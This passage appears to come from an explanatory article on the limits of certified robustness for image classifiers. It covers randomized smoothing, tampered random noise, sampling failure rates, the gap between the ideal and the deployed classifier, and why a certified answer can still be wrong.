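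The largest increase in an image's certified radius was 81-fold. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, no radius can exceed about 0.8, so that image's true radius must have been below 0.01. NIST's standard randomness tests did not detect the tampering, and Dahiya and colleagues want stricter tests for machine learning. Testing the finished noise should expose at least the strongest version of the attack, because the average of that noise is well above zero. The attack also requires control over the defender's software or hardware, which is far more access than an ordinary attacker has.

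### The ideal classifier and the deployed one

The smoothing theorem covers an ideal classifier that nobody can run, even with perfect arithmetic and noise, because it needs exact class probabilities. Cohen and colleagues call this the method's one major drawback. The deployed classifier relies on a limited number of random votes, so its answer can vary near the decision boundary. Maho and colleagues therefore propose defining an adversarial example by how often it fools such a classifier.

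Perturbations within the certified radius can therefore still affect the deployed classifier. In the earlier example, such a perturbation lowers the correct class's share of the votes to about 53%. A simple majority vote over 101 copies would then return the wrong class about a quarter of the time. The prediction algorithm of Cohen and colleagues avoids most such errors, but with 100 copies and α = 0.001 it would abstain more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 copies it would almost always answer correctly, though closer to the boundary it would need more.

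Certificates from sampling can also be wrong by bad luck, with a probability of at most α for each image. At the usual α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates over 10,000 images is at most

10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

Some of these ten certificates may still be true, because the real robust radius is often larger than the theorem can prove. On average, the failures inflate certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Reusing the same noise for all images, as Voráček and Hein do to save time, leaves this average unchanged but makes the failures dependent, so many could occur together.

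A tester who wants at most a 0.1% chance of any false certificate among the 10,000 can set α to 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁷. With 100,000 noisy copies, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. An online service that performs a million certifications at α = 0.001 could issue up to 1,000 false certificates.

### Which faults can be repaired

Rounding, faulty random numbers and sampling errors are implementation faults. Each has a known remedy, and the measured drawbacks of these remedies are mostly small. The main exception is CIFAR-10 under Lipschitz certification. The remedies work only for a specified machine and a trustworthy noise source, so a certificate should include details of both.

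Researchers can only partly overcome the limited scope of certificates. They can prove separate certificates for rotations or altered training labels, but every proof needs a precisely defined set of permitted changes, and an attacker can look for a change outside that set.

A certificate guarantees only that a model's answer stays the same within a given radius of the input, so a wrong answer can be certified. Swapping the names "cat" and "dog" in any model's output leaves every certificate valid with the same radius, because the answers still change at the same places, but it makes every correct cat or dog label wrong. A tighter proof could not detect the swap, since the proof uses the model and the input but never the true class. For the same reason, a certificate cannot reveal tampering. Two identical image files receive the same guarantee even if one came from a camera and the other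 from an attacker.

Developers can reduce misunderstanding by replacing "certified robust" with a statement of the norm, the radius, the arithmetic and the failure probability, and by adding that the model's prediction may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues recommend shared, open certification software, modelled on the OpenDP project for differential privacy, with careful checks of code and proofs. Such checks could catch rounding and random-number faults before anyone relies on the certificates.
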